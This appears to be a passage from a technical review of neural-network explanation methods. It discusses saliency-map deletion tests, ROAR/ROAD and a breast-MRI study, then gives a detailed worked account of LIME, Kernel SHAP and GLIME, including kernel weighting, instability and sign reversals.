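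*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar effect on small photographs. When pixels were removed in the order given by integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of them were gone. Grad-CAM, which produces smooth maps, was among the best methods, and smoothing the paper's own maps made them about as good. The same effect may explain some of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects.

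### Filling in the missing pixels

A retrained network can learn from the shape of the removed region. If a map highlights a whole bird, replacing those pixels with grey leaves a silhouette that may be enough to identify the species. Rong and colleagues pointed out this information leak in 2022 and proposed an alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), which fills the region with values interpolated from the surrounding pixels. This makes the outline harder to see and the image more natural. For example, a missing pixel between pixels with values of 0.4 and 0.6 would become roughly 0.5.

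Interpolation doesn't remove the advantage of smooth maps. When Song and colleagues repeated their experiment with ROAD, blurring improved the average score in 78 of 81 comparisons. They still recommend ROAR and ROAD, but with a measure of each map's smoothness. This is sensible, but a random map with equally large patches would be an even better comparison.

### Changing the test on breast scans

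In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show how much the details of a deletion test can matter in medicine. They used a transformer that classifies magnetic resonance images of the breast as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and removed patches from 116 test scans in four ways. Three of these replaced the patch with other values. "Black" and "white" used values far outside the range found in the scans, and "minimum" used the lowest value in the scan itself. The fourth, attention masking, made the transformer ignore the patch. The table gives deletion scores for some of the methods, where lower is better.

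| Method | Black | Minimum | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Rollout with gradients | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, all four rows are almost the same and HiResCAM looks no better than chance, but with attention masking it is clearly better. The extreme black value seems to disrupt the network wherever it appears, which hides the differences between the maps. Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking because it removes a patch without putting anything artificial in its place, although it works only for transformers.

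Attention rollout can't single out a class, so Poolpol and colleagues also averaged the Grad-CAM maps over all three classes for a fairer comparison. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, moving it from clearly better than attention rollout, which scored 0.413, to clearly worse. They infer that part of Grad-CAM's advantage comes from targeting a specific class. But the averaged version also used absolute gradients, so averaging over classes wasn't the only change.

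Poolpol and colleagues list patch size as another choice that can affect the results, but report no comparison of sizes. The random rectangles suggest the effect could be large. Removing a few big patches destroys different information from removing the same area in small pieces.

The study covers one network, which classified only 57% of the test scans correctly, so its ranking of methods may not hold elsewhere. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) found consistent trends when it replaced black pixels with blur, noise and other alternatives. The two results are compatible, since the black value in the breast scans was unusually extreme. But they don't show how to tell in advance whether the choice of replacement will matter, so it is safer to try several.

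Elisha and colleagues also object that deletion tests usually track the probability of only one class, so those tests can't check a map that explains why the network gave "sports car" a higher probability than "convertible". They test such a map by removing the highlighted pixels and tracking the probability of "convertible" minus that of "sports car". A larger difference means that the map highlighted pixels that separated the two classes.

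### Which claims the tests can refute

A bad test result can rule out a specific claim about a saliency map, but a good one is weaker evidence, because something that explains nothing about the network can also do well on each test.

| Test | Claim that a bad result counts against | What can do well without explaining the network |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | The map depends on what the network learned | Fresh random noise |
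| Shuffled labels | The map depends on the link between images and labels | Fresh random noise |
| Constant shift | The map depends only on the network's behaviour, and not on how the pixels are encoded | An edge detector, if the shift is the same for every pixel |
| Deletion and insertion | The highlighted pixels affect this output more than others do, with the chosen replacement | An order of removal that creates especially disruptive images |
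| ROAR and ROAD | The highlighted pixels contain information about the label that the remaining pixels lack | A large random rectangle |

Researchers still sometimes conclude too much when a method passes the randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the layers of an image transformer and found little similarity between the old and new maps. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The result suggests that the maps depend on the network's weights, but maps of random noise would have shown just as little similarity.

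## How LIME builds an explanation

LIME doesn't need access to a model's internals, so it also works for models such as random forests, whose outputs change in steps and have a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Occlusion doesn't need this access either, but it hides only one part of the input at a time, so it gave both inputs a score of zero in the network that computes min(x₁ + x₂, 1).

LIME hides random combinations of parts of the input and works out from the model's outputs how much each part contributed. With two inputs there are four combinations. The output is 0 when both inputs are missing and 1 otherwise. On average it is 1 when x₁ is present and 0.5 when x₁ is missing, so x₁ gets the difference, 0.5. x₂ also gets 0.5, and these are the same scores that integrated gradients gave.

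The algorithm that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016 has six steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or image patches.
2. Make many altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts switched off.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the probability of the class in question.
4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
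5. Choose the K parts that best account for the recorded probabilities.
6. Fit a linear model to those K parts. Its coefficients are the explanation.

The parts in step 1 can differ from the features the model uses. For example, a text classifier may turn every word into a vector of several hundred numbers, but LIME only records whether each word is present.

### What "off" means for text, images and tables

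| Input | Features | What happens to a feature that is off | Copies by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Distinct words | LIME deletes every occurrence of the word | 5,000 |
| Image | Superpixels | LIME fills the patch with its own average colour | 1,000 |
| Table | The range that each value falls in | LIME replaces the value with one from another range | 5,000 |

These are the current defaults of the LIME software package, and some differ from the 2016 paper.

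For text, LIME randomly chooses how many distinct words to delete, then which ones (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*). Every number from one to the total number of distinct words is equally likely, so a review with 15 distinct words is as likely to lose all of them as to lose one. LIME deletes every occurrence of a chosen word and gives each distinct word a single coefficient, even if "good" praises the acting in one sentence and follows "not" in the next.

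The package has a second setting that scores each word position separately and replaces removed words with a placeholder. Its documentation recommends this setting for classifiers that use word order, such as recurrent networks. However, the placeholder is a made-up word that may not have appeared in the network's training data.

For images, LIME's default method groups nearby pixels of similar colour into superpixels. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, counted about 60 superpixels per photograph on average. LIME then makes altered copies of the image, switching off each superpixel with probability 1/2. With 60 superpixels, nearly all copies have between 22 and 38 switched off. The network hardly ever gets a copy with only a few missing, so LIME is "local" for images only in a loose sense.

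As in deletion tests, the explanation depends partly on what replaces the missing pixels. Ribeiro and colleagues greyed out the missing superpixels, whereas the current software fills each one with its average colour unless the user picks another. A patch of clear blue sky looks almost the same when filled with its average blue, so its coefficient will be close to zero even if the network relies on the sky to recognise an aeroplane. Greying out the patch would reveal the effect but make the picture less natural. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) proposes a variant that fills the gaps with realistic content from an image generator.

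For tables of numbers, LIME needs a dataset, which the other two versions don't. The software divides each column into ranges containing equal shares of the data, four by default (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*). If the boundaries for age are 30, 42 and 55, the feature for a 47-year-old is "age between 42 and 55". To make a copy, LIME picks one of the four ranges at random and draws an age from it. The feature is on if LIME picked the person's own range and off otherwise.

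"Off" therefore means a different age, either lower or higher. Suppose a model's average risk for the four ranges, from youngest to oldest, is 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. The 47-year-old's range has a risk of 0.3, and the other three also average 0.3, so age gets a coefficient of zero even though the model depends heavily on it.

### The formula

LIME chooses the explanation g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

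where f is the model, L measures how badly g imitates f near the original input, and Ω measures how complicated g is. Ribeiro and colleagues intended this as a general recipe in which g could be a decision tree or a list of rules. They only tested linear models, for which L is a weighted squared loss:

L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over all the altered copies. Here z is the copy that the model receives, and z′ is the same copy as a list of ones and zeros that record which features are on. The weight of each copy comes from an exponential kernel:

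π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is the distance between the original input x and the copy, and σ is the kernel width. For text, D is the cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors. If a copy keeps a share s of the distinct words, the distance is 1 − √s. Deleting one of four distinct words gives a distance of 1 − √0.75 ≈ 0.13, and deleting three gives 0.5. The software divides by 2σ² instead of σ² and sets σ to 0.25, so the weights of these two copies are 0.87 and 0.14. The choice of σ is largely arbitrary, and Mardaoui and Garreau show that changing it can reverse the sign of a word's coefficient.

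The complexity term Ω is zero if the explanation uses at most K features and infinite otherwise. Testing every set of K features would take too long, since there are about 10 billion ways to choose 10 words out of 50. Ribeiro and colleagues approximated the search with the lasso, a form of regression that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients. A heavy penalty forces all the coefficients to zero. As the penalty shrinks, features enter the model, starting with the most useful, and LIME keeps the first K. It then refits the model on these K features without the penalty, because the penalty makes their coefficients too small.

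The current software normally selects features differently. If the explanation will use six or fewer, the software adds them one at a time. Otherwise, it fits a model with all the features and keeps those with the largest coefficients. It then fits the final model by ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the coefficients. Mardaoui and Garreau point out that this penalty has little effect with 5,000 copies of a text that has a few dozen distinct words.

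With more than two classes, LIME fits a separate linear model for each. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain the Inception network's predictions for a photograph of a dog and a guitar. The network gave probabilities of 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". The guitar was acoustic, and the explanation for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this should increase trust in the network because its mistake was reasonable. But a reasonable-looking patch is only evidence that the explanation is plausible. A direct check would be to hide the fretboard and see whether "electric guitar" is still the top prediction.

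### "Not good", worked through

Suppose a classifier scores how positive a review is, and the review is just the two words "not good". Only four copies are possible, so LIME can try them all. To keep the arithmetic simple, each copy has the same weight.

| Words left | Model's score | Linear fit | Score minus fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| not good | 0.1 | 0.275 | −0.175 |
| good | 0.9 | 0.725 | +0.175 |
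| not | 0.4 | 0.225 | +0.175 |
| none | 0.5 | 0.675 | −0.175 |

With equal weights, the coefficient of a word is the average score with the word minus the average score without it:

not: (0.1 + 0.4) / 2 − (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.25 − 0.70 = −0.45

good: (0.1 + 0.9) / 2 − (0.4 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.50 − 0.45 = +0.05

The fit also has a constant, 0.675, which makes its average prediction equal to the model's. For the full review, the fit predicts 0.675 − 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.275, but the model's score is 0.1.

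More samples wouldn't reduce this error, because the fit already uses every possible copy. The cause is an interaction between the words. Adding "good" to an empty review raises the score by 0.4, and adding it after "not" lowers the score by 0.3. A linear model has to give "good" the same effect in both cases, so it settles on the average, 0.05. Someone reading the explanation would conclude that "good" barely matters, although deleting it from this review would raise the score from 0.1 to 0.4. (A kernel that gave the empty copy almost no weight would change the coefficients to about −0.8 and −0.3.)

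One extra term for the pair would make the fit exact:

score = 0.5 − 0.1 × not + 0.4 × good − 0.7 × (not and good)

The last term is the interaction, and it is larger than either word's own effect. But ten words form 45 pairs, and few people could make sense of an explanation with 55 coefficients, one for each word and each pair. LIME leaves out the interactions to keep the explanation short, which introduces some error.

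Ribeiro and colleagues suggested estimating the linear fit's error from the altered copies and showing it with the explanation. For this example, the LIME package calculates the fit's prediction for the original input (0.275) and R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the fit accounts for (0.63). Both numbers are worth checking before relying on a LIME explanation, because the bar chart of coefficients looks equally convincing for a good fit and a bad one.

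Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved in *Explaining the Explainer* that, for a version of LIME for tabular data, the fit is generally inexact at the original input even when the model is linear. One likely reason is that the model uses an exact value, such as an age of 47, while LIME's fit uses only the range that contains it, such as 42 to 55.

A good fit also does not help if the features are wrong for the task. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The colour covers the whole picture, so no set of superpixels can explain the label.

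Later in 2016, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin raised another problem with linear explanations in *Nothing Else Matters*: people can't tell which other inputs they apply to. They proposed using a rule called an anchor instead, which is the shortest set of conditions under which the prediction almost always stays the same, whatever happens to the rest of the input. If the classifier calls a review negative when its score is below 0.5, then "not" is an anchor for "not good", because the review is negative with or without "good". It is easier to tell when this rule applies than when two coefficients do, but the rule leaves out how much each word changes the score.

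The researchers compared anchors with linear explanations on income and hospital readmission data, using models made of 400 decision trees. When both covered the same share of cases, anchors predicted the models' outputs more accurately. Two short rules covered 65% of the income data and 81% of the hospital data. The researchers acknowledge that the models behaved simply for most of these cases, which favours rules.

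### Does LIME find the features a model uses?

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models that people can read directly, so that they had a correct answer to check its explanations against. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, using at most ten words from each review. They then compared those words with the ten LIME listed, for 400 test reviews in each collection.

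On average, LIME found more than 90% of the words the models had used, for both kinds of model and both collections. A second method, which removed words one at a time until the prediction changed, did much worse on decision trees, where removing a single word often has no effect. A third method, which approximated the whole model with one smooth function and used its gradient, missed many of the words on both kinds of model.

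This is good evidence that LIME can find the relevant words in a simple model, which is a minimum requirement. But the score doesn't penalise wrong words. If a decision tree used four words for a review and LIME listed those four and six others, LIME would still score 100%. The score also doesn't depend on the size or sign of the coefficients. In the "not good" example, LIME would score 100% for listing both words, despite the misleading coefficient for "good". Logistic regression also suits LIME particularly well, because it adds up the words' contributions before the final sigmoid, much as LIME's own fit does.

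A second test included models that are hard to interpret, such as a random forest of 1,000 trees. Ribeiro and colleagues marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if removing those features from the input changed it. They then used LIME's linear fit to guess which predictions would change. LIME identified the trustworthy predictions better than the other methods for all four types of model and both collections.

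This comes closer to testing the coefficients, since the linear fit had to predict how the model would respond to a changed input. But the comparison was uneven. For the word-removal method and for random lists of features, a prediction counted as untrustworthy if even one marked feature appeared in the explanation, however little it mattered. Only the gradient method could weigh the features as LIME did. Neither test used a recurrent or convolutional network.

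### The cost of running the model

LIME spends most of its time running the model, so how long it takes depends on the model's speed and the number of copies, not on the size of the training data. In 2016, explaining a prediction from a random forest with 1,000 trees took under three seconds without a graphics processor or parallel computing, while explaining one from Inception took about ten minutes.

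LIME currently uses 1,000 copies of an image by default. Running a network on all of them takes about ten seconds if it needs 10 milliseconds per image. LIME can use the same copies to explain every class, because each run of the network returns all the class probabilities. Integrated gradients still needs much less computation, but it requires access to the gradients. Garreau and Mardaoui used 20 steps for integrated gradients, compared with 1,000 runs for LIME.

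### Choosing explanations that represent the whole model

Few people would read a thousand explanations to judge a model, so Ribeiro and colleagues proposed submodular pick, which selects a few explanations that together cover the model's most important features.

The method first explains a large set of inputs and puts the results in a table with one row per input and one column per feature. Each cell holds the absolute value of a coefficient. The importance of a feature is the square root of its column total, so features that matter in many explanations score highest:

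Iⱼ = √(W₁ⱼ + W₂ⱼ + … + Wₙⱼ)

The coverage of a selection is the total importance of the features that appear in it at least once. For simplicity, every coefficient in this example with five film reviews is 0 or 1.

| Review | boring | plot | acting | music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Importance | 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |

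Suppose a user has time for two explanations. Review 2 has the highest coverage, 2 + 1.41 + 1 = 4.41, so the method picks it first. Review 1 has the next highest coverage on its own, 3.41, but it would add nothing because review 2 already includes both of its words. Review 5 adds 1 for "music", so the method picks it second.

Finding the best possible selection takes too long for large tables, so the method adds one explanation at a time, choosing whichever increases coverage most. An explanation adds less coverage when the selection already includes some of its features. This property, called submodularity, guarantees that the procedure reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

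Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method with people and with simulated users. The simulated users had to choose the better of two random forests. The researchers added ten artificial features that helped predict the label in the training and validation data but not in the test data. The two forests had almost the same validation accuracy, but their test accuracy differed by at least 5%. The simulated users distrusted any artificial feature they saw in an explanation and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on such features. Across 800 runs, they chose correctly more often with submodular pick than with randomly selected explanations, especially when they saw only a few. *Nothing Else Matters*, by the same researchers, found that submodular pick greatly increased the share of cases that a few explanations covered, without making them less accurate.

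The simulated users knew which features were artificial, but a real user may not recognise a shortcut when they see one. Submodular pick also favours common features, so a small selection can leave out a shortcut that affects only a few inputs. Any errors in the explanations also carry over into the selection.

The method also takes a lot of computation. By default, the software explains 1,000 inputs and returns five of the explanations, which takes 5 million runs of the model at 5,000 copies per input. Ribeiro and colleagues left its use on images for future work because the columns would have no fixed meaning. The twelfth superpixel of one photograph has nothing to do with the twelfth superpixel of another, unlike a word such as "boring", which is the same feature in every review.

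### Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected that LIME's kernel and complexity penalty are rules of thumb. They proposed Kernel SHAP, which uses the same kind of regression with different weights and no limit on the number of features. If a copy has k of M features on, its weight is

π = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. The table compares this with LIME's default weights for a text of four distinct words.

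| Words deleted | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Infinite |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.0003 | Infinite |

LIME gives a copy less weight the further it is from the original text. Kernel SHAP's weights are symmetric, so a copy with only one word left gets the same weight as a copy with one word missing. Kernel SHAP also gives infinite weight to the full text and the empty one, which forces the fit to be exact for both.

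These weights produce Shapley values, which come from game theory. Each value is an average over every order of switching the features, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged as an alternative to integrated gradients. Lundberg and Lee showed that no other additive explanation has all three of these properties: the coefficients and the constant add up to the model's output, features missing from the input get zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model increases the feature's effect or leaves it the same. LIME's usual weights can violate the first property, the third or both.

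For "not good", Kernel SHAP gives the same coefficients as the equal-weight fit, −0.45 and +0.05. But its constant is 0.5, the model's score for the empty text, so its prediction for the full review is exactly 0.1, the same as the model's. The fit still can't represent the interaction between the two words, so it gives 0.55 for "good" alone, where the model gives 0.9, and 0.05 for "not" alone, where the model gives 0.4. Its total squared error over the four copies is twice that of the equal-weight fit. Matching the model's score for the full review is useful for dividing up one prediction completely, but it doesn't make the fit a better guide to what happens when a word is removed.

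With more features, the coefficients usually differ as well. Suppose a network that recognises a shape outputs 1 if three particular superpixels are all present and 0 otherwise. Garreau and Mardaoui show that LIME with a very wide kernel gives each of p such superpixels a coefficient of 1/2ᵖ⁻¹, which is 0.25 for three. Kernel SHAP gives each of them a third, so the coefficients add up to 1. For ten superpixels, LIME's coefficients are only about 0.002 each, while Kernel SHAP's are 0.1. Kernel SHAP's result is easier to interpret here, because LIME's tiny coefficients could be mistaken for noise even though the network needs all ten superpixels.

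An exact Kernel SHAP calculation needs every combination of features, and 15 features have 32,768 combinations. In practice, Kernel SHAP therefore uses random samples, as LIME does. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) added confidence intervals and a way to determine automatically how many samples are needed, and suggested that similar methods might work for LIME.

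## What LIME's coefficients mean and why they change between runs

LIME's coefficients depend partly on the model and partly on how LIME makes and weights its altered copies of the input. These two effects are hard to separate for a deep network because nobody knows the correct explanation. Several researchers have therefore worked out what LIME does with linear models and small decision trees, where it's easy to see which features matter.

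### Linear models of tabular data

In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg proved that for a linear model, LIME's average coefficients are proportional to the gradient. If the model ignores a feature, its coefficient approaches zero. They tested this on ten features with the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, which ignores the other eight. LIME gave x₁ a coefficient of about 11.4, x₂ about −4.1 and the rest roughly zero. The theory also held approximately for a non-linear model of Boston house prices.

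The model is equally sensitive to x₁ and x₂, but the first coefficient is almost three times as large as the second. This is because LIME records only whether each copy's value falls in the same range as the original value. For a linear model, the coefficient works out as

coefficient = slope × (average value inside the input's range − average value outside it)

where the kernel weights both averages. The second factor differs from feature to feature, so a larger coefficient doesn't always mean that the model is more sensitive to that feature. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against reading too much into the sizes.

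The second factor can also be zero, in which case LIME misses the feature however steep the slope is. When Garreau and von Luxburg changed the kernel width from 1 to 0.53 in the same experiment, the coefficient of x₂ disappeared while that of x₁ stayed clearly non-zero. At that width, the weighted averages inside and outside the range of x₂ happened to be equal.

This experiment used a simplified version of LIME. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg found that with the software's default weights, the kernel width has no effect on LIME's coefficients for a linear model. But the number of ranges can cause the same problem. Suppose a feature's values are spread evenly from −10 to 10, the input has the value 1, and the model has a slope of 1.

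| Number of ranges | Input's range | Average inside | Average of the other ranges | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 to 5 | 2.5 | −0.83 | 3.33 |
| 5 | −2 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With five ranges, the input is in the middle one, and the effects of the ranges on either side cancel out. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME 100 times on a linear model with ten features of this kind. For an input near the centre, changing from four ranges to five brought every coefficient close to zero. Rerunning LIME with a new random seed would not reveal the problem, because the coefficients would be close to zero every time.

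LIME also treats different inputs as identical when all their values fall in the same ranges. With age boundaries of 30, 42 and 55, a 43-year-old and a 54-year-old who match on the other ranges get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, but a 41-year-old can get a quite different one. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that this may explain why other researchers found LIME unstable when they changed an input slightly.

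### Decision trees and distant copies

LIME's results for decision trees are less reassuring. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a person is in the second of four age ranges and the third of four income ranges, and 0 otherwise. For someone in the second age range but the first income range, the output is 0, and changing only their age would not change it.

If LIME weights its copies equally, the model's average output is 0.25 for copies that keep the person's age range and 0 for those that don't. Age therefore gets a coefficient of 0.25, and income gets about −0.08. The explanation implies that the person's age raises the score, but age has no effect unless income changes too.

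Garreau and von Luxburg found this pattern in a theoretical analysis and in experiments with two features. Coefficients were small, as they should be, for most inputs far from the region where the output was 1. But they could be large for an input that fell within the region's range on one feature, even if it was far outside the range on the other. This happens because LIME's copies cover the whole range of the data, including people with very different incomes. A narrower kernel reduces the influence of distant copies but doesn't remove it.

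If a model is the sum of two others, LIME's coefficients for it are the sums of the coefficients for those two, apart from sampling noise and a small effect of the penalty. The explanation of a random forest is therefore the average of the explanations of its trees. This makes forests easier to analyse, but misleading coefficients from the trees can carry over to the forest.

### What the coefficients measure for text and images

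Mardaoui and Garreau reached similar conclusions about text. For small decision trees, LIME gives large coefficients to the words that decide the prediction. For a linear model, a word's coefficient is approximately its weight in the model times its TF-IDF value, which is high for words that are frequent in the text and rare in other texts. A word with a weight of 2 and a TF-IDF value of 0.3 would get a coefficient of about 0.6.

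For images and a linear model, Garreau and Mardaoui derived the coefficient of a superpixel:

coefficient = sum over its pixels of weight × (pixel value − replacement value)

Suppose a superpixel has two pixels with values 0.6 and 0.8, and the model gives them weights of 2 and 1. If LIME replaces the superpixel with black, the coefficient is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. If LIME replaces it with its average value, 0.7, the coefficient is 2 × (−0.1) + 1 × 0.1 = −0.1. The sign changes even though the model and the image are the same. Both coefficients are correct, but the first compares the superpixel with black and the second compares it with a flat patch of the same average brightness, so an explanation is incomplete if it doesn't state the replacement.

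These theoretical results describe the coefficients that LIME approaches as the number of copies grows. For images, Garreau and Mardaoui proved that LIME's coefficients settle on fixed values, but the number of copies that guarantees this grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels, so doubling the superpixels multiplies it by 128. LIME may need far fewer copies in practice, but the proof doesn't show that the default of 1,000 is enough.

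Two explanations of the same prediction can differ because LIME drew different random copies, because the kernel width changed, or because the features or their replacements changed. Drawing more copies reduces only the first kind of difference.

### How the kernel width can reverse a sign

The review "not good" shows the effect of the kernel width without any randomness, since LIME can try all four copies. With equal weights, the coefficients were −0.45 for "not" and +0.05 for "good". A narrower kernel might instead give the full review a weight of 1, each single word 0.5 and the empty review 0.25. With these weights, the coefficient of each word is still an average with the word minus an average without it, but the averages are now weighted:

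not: (1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) / 1.5 − (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5) / 0.75 = 0.20 − 0.77 = −0.57

good: (1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 1.5 − (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.5) / 0.75 = 0.37 − 0.43 = −0.07

The coefficient of "good" has changed from slightly positive to slightly negative. The table shows the results for even narrower kernels. The model's real score for the full review is 0.1.

| Weight of each single word | Weight of the empty review | "not" | "good" | Fit's score for "not good" |
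|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.45 | +0.05 | 0.28 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.57 | −0.07 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.74 | −0.24 | 0.11 |

The coefficient of "good" is an average of its two effects, −0.3 after "not" and +0.4 alone, weighted according to the kernel width. A narrow kernel gives more weight to the effect in the actual review, as a local explanation should, and brings the fit's score for the full review closer to 0.1.

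Sign changes like this also occur with real models. For one text, Mardaoui and Garreau found that the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a kernel width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, the coefficient for colour intensity in a model of wine data changed sign in the same way.

A narrow kernel is difficult to use with more than a few features, even though it seems well suited to a local explanation. An image with 20 superpixels has about a million possible copies, and only 21 of them have at most one superpixel missing. LIME rarely draws any of those 21, and a narrow kernel gives almost no weight to the others.

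### Random sampling and GLIME

In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) tested how much LIME's explanations change when only the random copies change. They used one ImageNet photograph from each of 100 classes and explained each prediction with ten random seeds. LIME's usual segmentation method also depends on a seed, so they fixed that seed to keep the superpixels the same.

They compared the 20 superpixels with the largest coefficients using the Jaccard index, which is the number of superpixels two lists share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two lists of 20 with 12 in common have an index of 12/28, or 0.43. If an image has 60 superpixels, two random lists of 20 would score about 0.2.

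For a ResNet-18 and a kernel width of 0.25, LIME's index was about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 copies. For one photograph it was still below 0.4 with 16,384 copies. The explanations varied between runs, and because the fit's R² was almost zero, they also gave very little information about the model.

Tan and colleagues trace this to the weights of the copies. They used the formula

weight = exp(−k / σ²)

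where k is the number of missing superpixels and σ is the kernel width. With a width of 0.25, a copy with one superpixel missing has a weight of about 10⁻⁷. If 10 of 20 are missing, the weight is about 10⁻⁷⁰. In a run with 1,000 copies, there is only about a 2% chance of getting even one copy with no more than one superpixel missing. The original image, which has a weight of 1, is then almost the only sample that counts.

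The penalty in LIME's final regression normally hardly matters, but it becomes important when the altered copies have very little total weight. If that weight is only 0.001, for example, better coefficients reduce the weighted error very little, so the penalty pushes the coefficients towards zero and tiny random differences determine their order.

Tan and colleagues' remedy, GLIME-Binomial, draws copies close to the original in the first place and gives them all equal weight. It keeps each superpixel with probability

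1 / (1 + exp(−1/σ²))

which is 0.73 for a width of 1. An image with 20 superpixels would then lose about five of them on average, instead of ten. Tan and colleagues prove that this approaches the same explanation as LIME when the number of copies grows. In their tests, it gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 copies.

A second version, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the input instead of hiding parts of it. The table gives the Jaccard index for both versions with 1,024 copies. It also includes ALIME, an earlier method that uses a separately trained network to measure distances between inputs.

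| Kernel width | GLIME-Binomial | GLIME-Gauss | ALIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.998 | 0.911 | 0.803 |
| 0.5 | 0.772 | 0.912 | 0.688 |
| 1 | 0.725 | 0.915 | 0.660 |
| 5 | 0.661 | 0.910 | 0.640 |

The figure of 0.998 is weaker evidence than it appears. By the formula above, GLIME-Binomial with a width of 0.25 keeps each superpixel with a probability of about 0.9999999. For an image with 60 superpixels, fewer than one copy in 100,000 would differ from the original. If the experiment followed the formula, the explanations may have been stable mainly because the input almost never changed. The results for GLIME-Binomial at larger widths and for GLIME-Gauss are better evidence that the method works.

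The figures for LIME may also exaggerate the problem for ordinary users. Tan and colleagues calculated weights from the number of missing superpixels, but the software uses cosine distance by default, according to Garreau and Mardaoui. A width of 0.25 has a very different effect with the two distances.

| Superpixels missing, out of 20 | Weight in the GLIME tests | Weight with the cosine distance |
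|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.99 |
| 5 | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ | 0.87 |
| 10 | 3 × 10⁻⁷⁰ | 0.50 |

With the cosine distance, a typical copy still has half the weight of the original image, so the penalty doesn't dominate the weighting. The GLIME-Binomial result at a width of 5 is probably a better guide to ordinary LIME, because that setting keeps each superpixel with a probability of 0.51 and weights the copies equally, much as LIME does by default. Its index of 0.661 means two runs shared roughly 16 of their top 20 superpixels. This is much better than 0.4, but a user who ran LIME twice would still see several differences.

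The default weights do little to make the explanation local. Tan and colleagues found that LIME's copies of ImageNet photographs are typically far from the original, at a distance of about 0.7 times the length of the original image's vector. If copies with half the image missing count half as much as the original, the coefficients mostly describe how the network responds to heavily damaged images. Users therefore have to trade the steadier explanations of a wide kernel against the more local explanations of a narrow one. Sampling closer to the original, as GLIME does, is a sensible way to improve both stability and locality.

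Tan and colleagues also asked ten people to rate explanations from 1 to 5. For correct predictions, they rated how well the explanation matched their intuition, and GLIME averaged 3.37 against LIME's 2.96. For incorrect predictions, they rated how much the explanation helped them understand the error, and GLIME averaged 3.42 against LIME's 2.33. These ratings are evidence of plausibility from a very small group, and they don't show that people understood the errors correctly.

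### What the alternatives give up

Each way of stabilising LIME makes it harder to use or interpret. GLIME-Gauss removes one arbitrary choice because it doesn't need a replacement colour. But its coefficients describe the effect of small amounts of noise instead of the effect of removing part of an image, and most people find the effect of noise harder to picture.

Tan and colleagues describe several older alternatives. DLIME gives the same explanation every time because it uses a cluster of similar training examples instead of random copies. However, it needs access to the training data, and the chosen examples may not be close enough to the input for a good local fit. ALIME needs a second network, which can introduce its own errors. Another method uses statistical tests to decide how many copies are necessary, but it takes much more computing time.

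None of these changes solves the problem in "not good", where the linear fit already uses every possible copy. A more flexible surrogate model, such as a decision tree, could solve it. The tree could split first on whether "not" is present and then on whether "good" is, and its four leaves would match the model's four scores exactly. The GLIME framework allows decision trees and other non-linear surrogates.

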